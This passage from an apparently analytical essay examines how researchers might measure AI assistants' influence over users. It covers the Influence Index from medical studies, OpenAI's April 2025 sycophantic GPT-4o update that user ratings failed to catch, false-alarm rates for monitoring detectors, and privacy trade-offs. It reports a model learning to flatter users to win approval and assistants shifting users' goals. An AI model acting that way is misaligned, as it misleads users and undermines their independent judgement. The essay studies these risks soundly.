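To measure deference, researchers need to know what a person would have decided before seeing the advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with about 330 practitioners and 15,000 decisions. The practitioners made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis.

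The first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. If all three are right, the doctor and the AI agree, but the advice didn't change the diagnosis. If the first diagnosis is right but the advice and the final diagnosis are wrong, the AI has misled the doctor. A measure of final agreement counts both cases as agreement.

The researchers' Influence Index avoids this problem by subtracting agreement before the advice from agreement after it:

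*Influence Index = A(final decision, AI) − A(first decision, AI)*

*A* is agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a doctor's agreement with the AI rises from 0.40 to 0.67, the index is 0.27.

| Study | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Decisions changed after advice | Influence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |
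| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |

Agreement was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but doctors changed their decisions four times as often with the X-rays. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The zero for MRI scans is also doubtful, because the paper's separate figures for groups of MRI readers are all positive, from 0.03 to 0.18. Still, the share of changed decisions shows that agreement is a poor measure of influence.

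The patterns also help to distinguish learning from deference. Across the four studies, Campagner and colleagues found that doctors who were right at first abandoned their answer after wrong advice about once for every five times they kept it. Researchers could repeat this test over several months with consenting users of an assistant, occasionally giving them wrong but harmless advice. Users who come to accept more good advice but no more bad advice are learning when to trust the assistant, while those who accept more of both are becoming more deferential.

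For questions with no answer key, such as whether to move to another city, researchers could randomly vary which option the assistant recommends. If a user tends to follow the recommendation whichever option it favors, the assistant is largely making the choice.

Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their studies do not follow people over time. Over months, the Influence Index could become misleading because a person's first decision on a case, made before seeing the AI's advice, may already reflect earlier advice. Suppose a doctor's first decisions agree with the AI's at a level of 0.4 initially and 0.9 a year later. If seeing the advice then changes none of the doctor's decisions, the index is zero, even though the doctor may have absorbed the AI's judgement. Researchers would also need to track first decisions over time and compare them with those of doctors who had not used the AI.

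### Telling a reversal from learning and delegation

A runner might decide to follow an assistant's training plan while remaining free to stop. The runner then rejects no suggestions, copies the plan exactly and asks every morning, "Can I run today?" Adding up these three signals would only make the false alarm look more certain, because all three result from the runner's own decision to follow the plan.

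A useful combination needs tests on which learning, delegation and a reversal would give different results.

| Test | Learning | Chosen delegation | Reversal of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked away from the assistant | Judgements change, and the user can defend them | Goals stay much the same | Goals and judgements move toward the model's |
| Deliberately bad advice | User rejects more of it over time | User may accept it, but sets tighter limits after finding the error | User accepts more of it, even after finding errors |
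| Wishes recorded at the start | User wanted to learn, or can explain the change | User chose the arrangement and its limits | User did not want the change and can't explain it |
| A planned break | Knowledge remains | Work slows, but the user can still make decisions | User struggles to decide what they want |

The two most informative signals are probably the user's drift when away from the assistant, measured against a comparison group, and the user's response to bad advice. Together they show that the model has changed the user and that the user isn't checking its advice. The user's recorded wishes help show whether the user chose this, and repeating the tests some months later shows whether it lasts. People will often give mixed results, such as learning about nutrition while handing over decisions about a marriage, so researchers should test each area of life separately.

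One rough way to compare the two directions of influence is to count how often the user and the model each give way when they disagree about the user's goals. If the user gives way in 18 of 20 disagreements, the model is prevailing. But a sycophantic assistant would rarely disagree, so researchers would have to instruct it to raise objections.

None of the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim, Shi, Akbulut and their colleagues combined all these tests, so it is still unclear how large a change should count as a reversal.

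### How good ratings misled OpenAI

User approval is one of the easiest signals for a company to collect, and it was part of the reason OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI, its automated tests of chat, personality and skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI said these users seemed to like the update.

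The main warning came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before release. Some of them felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the unease of a few testers against good numbers and released the update.

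The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well. In its first statement on the episode, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

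OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes make the company more likely to notice a sycophantic model, but they don't measure whether a model has changed its users.

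### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if control rarely passed to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that control passes to the model in 1 conversation in 1,300, the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. It would raise about 14 false alarms for every real case it caught.

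Out of 1.3 million conversations, 1,000 are true cases, and the detector catches 900. It also flags 1% of the other 1,299,000, or 12,990. The share of alarms that are real is

*900 / (900 + 12,990) ≈ 0.065*

So only 6 or 7 of every 100 alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,400 ordinary conversations.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and an alarm is raised only when both flag a conversation. If their errors are independent, they catch 810 true cases and raise about 130 false alarms, so 86% of alarms are real. But if the second detector also flags half of the conversations the first wrongly flags, there are about 6,500 false alarms, and only 11% of alarms are real. Two classifiers applied to the same role-play could easily make the same mistake, but a transcript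 and a survey completed away from the assistant are less likely to.

False alarms also accumulate. If a user has five conversations a week, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>260</sup>, or about 93%. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster among people who write fiction or enjoy role-play, and a detector might flag them repeatedly.

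Estimates of how common a condition is have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If nobody were attached, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the same figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can matter a lot for such rare events, and that catching enough true cases means tolerating some false positives.

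### Privacy and people wrongly flagged

Detecting a lasting change requires linking a person's conversations over months, including those about health, sex, money and family. If employees checked every alarm in the example above, about 93 of every 100 private conversations they read would have nothing wrong with them.

The consequences could extend beyond the company. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. The feature is for people who may be struggling, and a possible emergency can justify some false alarms. Telling a woman's husband that she may be relying too heavily on an assistant would be much harder to justify, especially if she was asking it how to leave him.

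Stronger privacy protection can make errors harder to find. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations with a tool that shows them only categories and percentages. Claude sorts the conversations, and a badly worded question can lead it to use misleading categories. Researchers can't read the original conversations to check. Some questions that had worked on public WildChat conversations produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

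False alarms would do less harm if only the user saw the results and was free to ignore them. For example, an assistant could offer to show how a fresh copy of itself would answer the same question, or what the user wrote about their goals six months ago. But someone who had already lost control might be the least likely to look.

### What companies and public bodies measure

Much of the current monitoring examines the model's replies. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the model that harms a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The test introduced with that month's GPT-5 update checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with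 50% for the previous version. This shows that the model's replies improved, but not that users became less dependent.

Tests in 2026 have used both real and simulated conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in real conversations stripped of identifying details, and estimated how often it produced forbidden content. Like other replays, this can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental health tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

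The same document describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. This is closer to following a person over time, but the reported tests concern self-harm and violence and don't compare a user's opinions or goals at two points in time.

OpenAI and MIT followed the same people throughout the month-long ChatGPT trial. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before that project.

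Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It recommends interviewing users and running randomised trials. An outside group at the University of Oxford has reported early results on how people feel while using Claude. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These patterns don't show who influenced whom, since a cheerful user may also make Claude warmer.

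The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, puts more emphasis on human experiments. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* lists five ways to study AI influence: testing whether models refuse to influence people, simulating conversations, having experts attack the model, analysing chat logs, and running randomised trials. The first two are the most common because they are cheap to repeat, but Gausen argues that only trials with people can properly measure the effect on them. The institute's studies have involved nearly 100,000 participants, including about 16,000 in games where AI systems tried to extract secrets from them. Most of its evidence on persuasion comes from single conversations, but it also produced Kirk and colleagues' longer trial.

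| Organisation | What it measured | Did it follow the same people? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, live estimates | Signs of emotional attachment in a given week | The published figures are totals, not individual histories |
| OpenAI, safety context | Warning signs of self-harm or violence | It links conversations, but not to measure changes in views |
| OpenAI and MIT | Loneliness, dependence and whom people confide in | Yes, for 28 days in a trial |
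| Anthropic | Disempowerment potential | No, one conversation at a time |
| Google DeepMind (Akbulut and colleagues) | Closeness to a chatbot and willingness to take advice | Yes, for five days in a trial |
| UK AI Security Institute (Kirk and colleagues) | Attachment, wellbeing and the wish for AI companionship | Yes, for four weeks in a trial |

A company could fill part of this gap with a panel of volunteers. They would record their views and goals before using a new assistant, then answer the same questions every few months on a separate website. The company could randomly give some of them a version that adapts less to its user. It could then compare the groups' averages to see whether adaptation changes people's views and goals, without having to decide which individuals had lost control. An outside body could hold the answers so the company could not use them to personalise the assistant.
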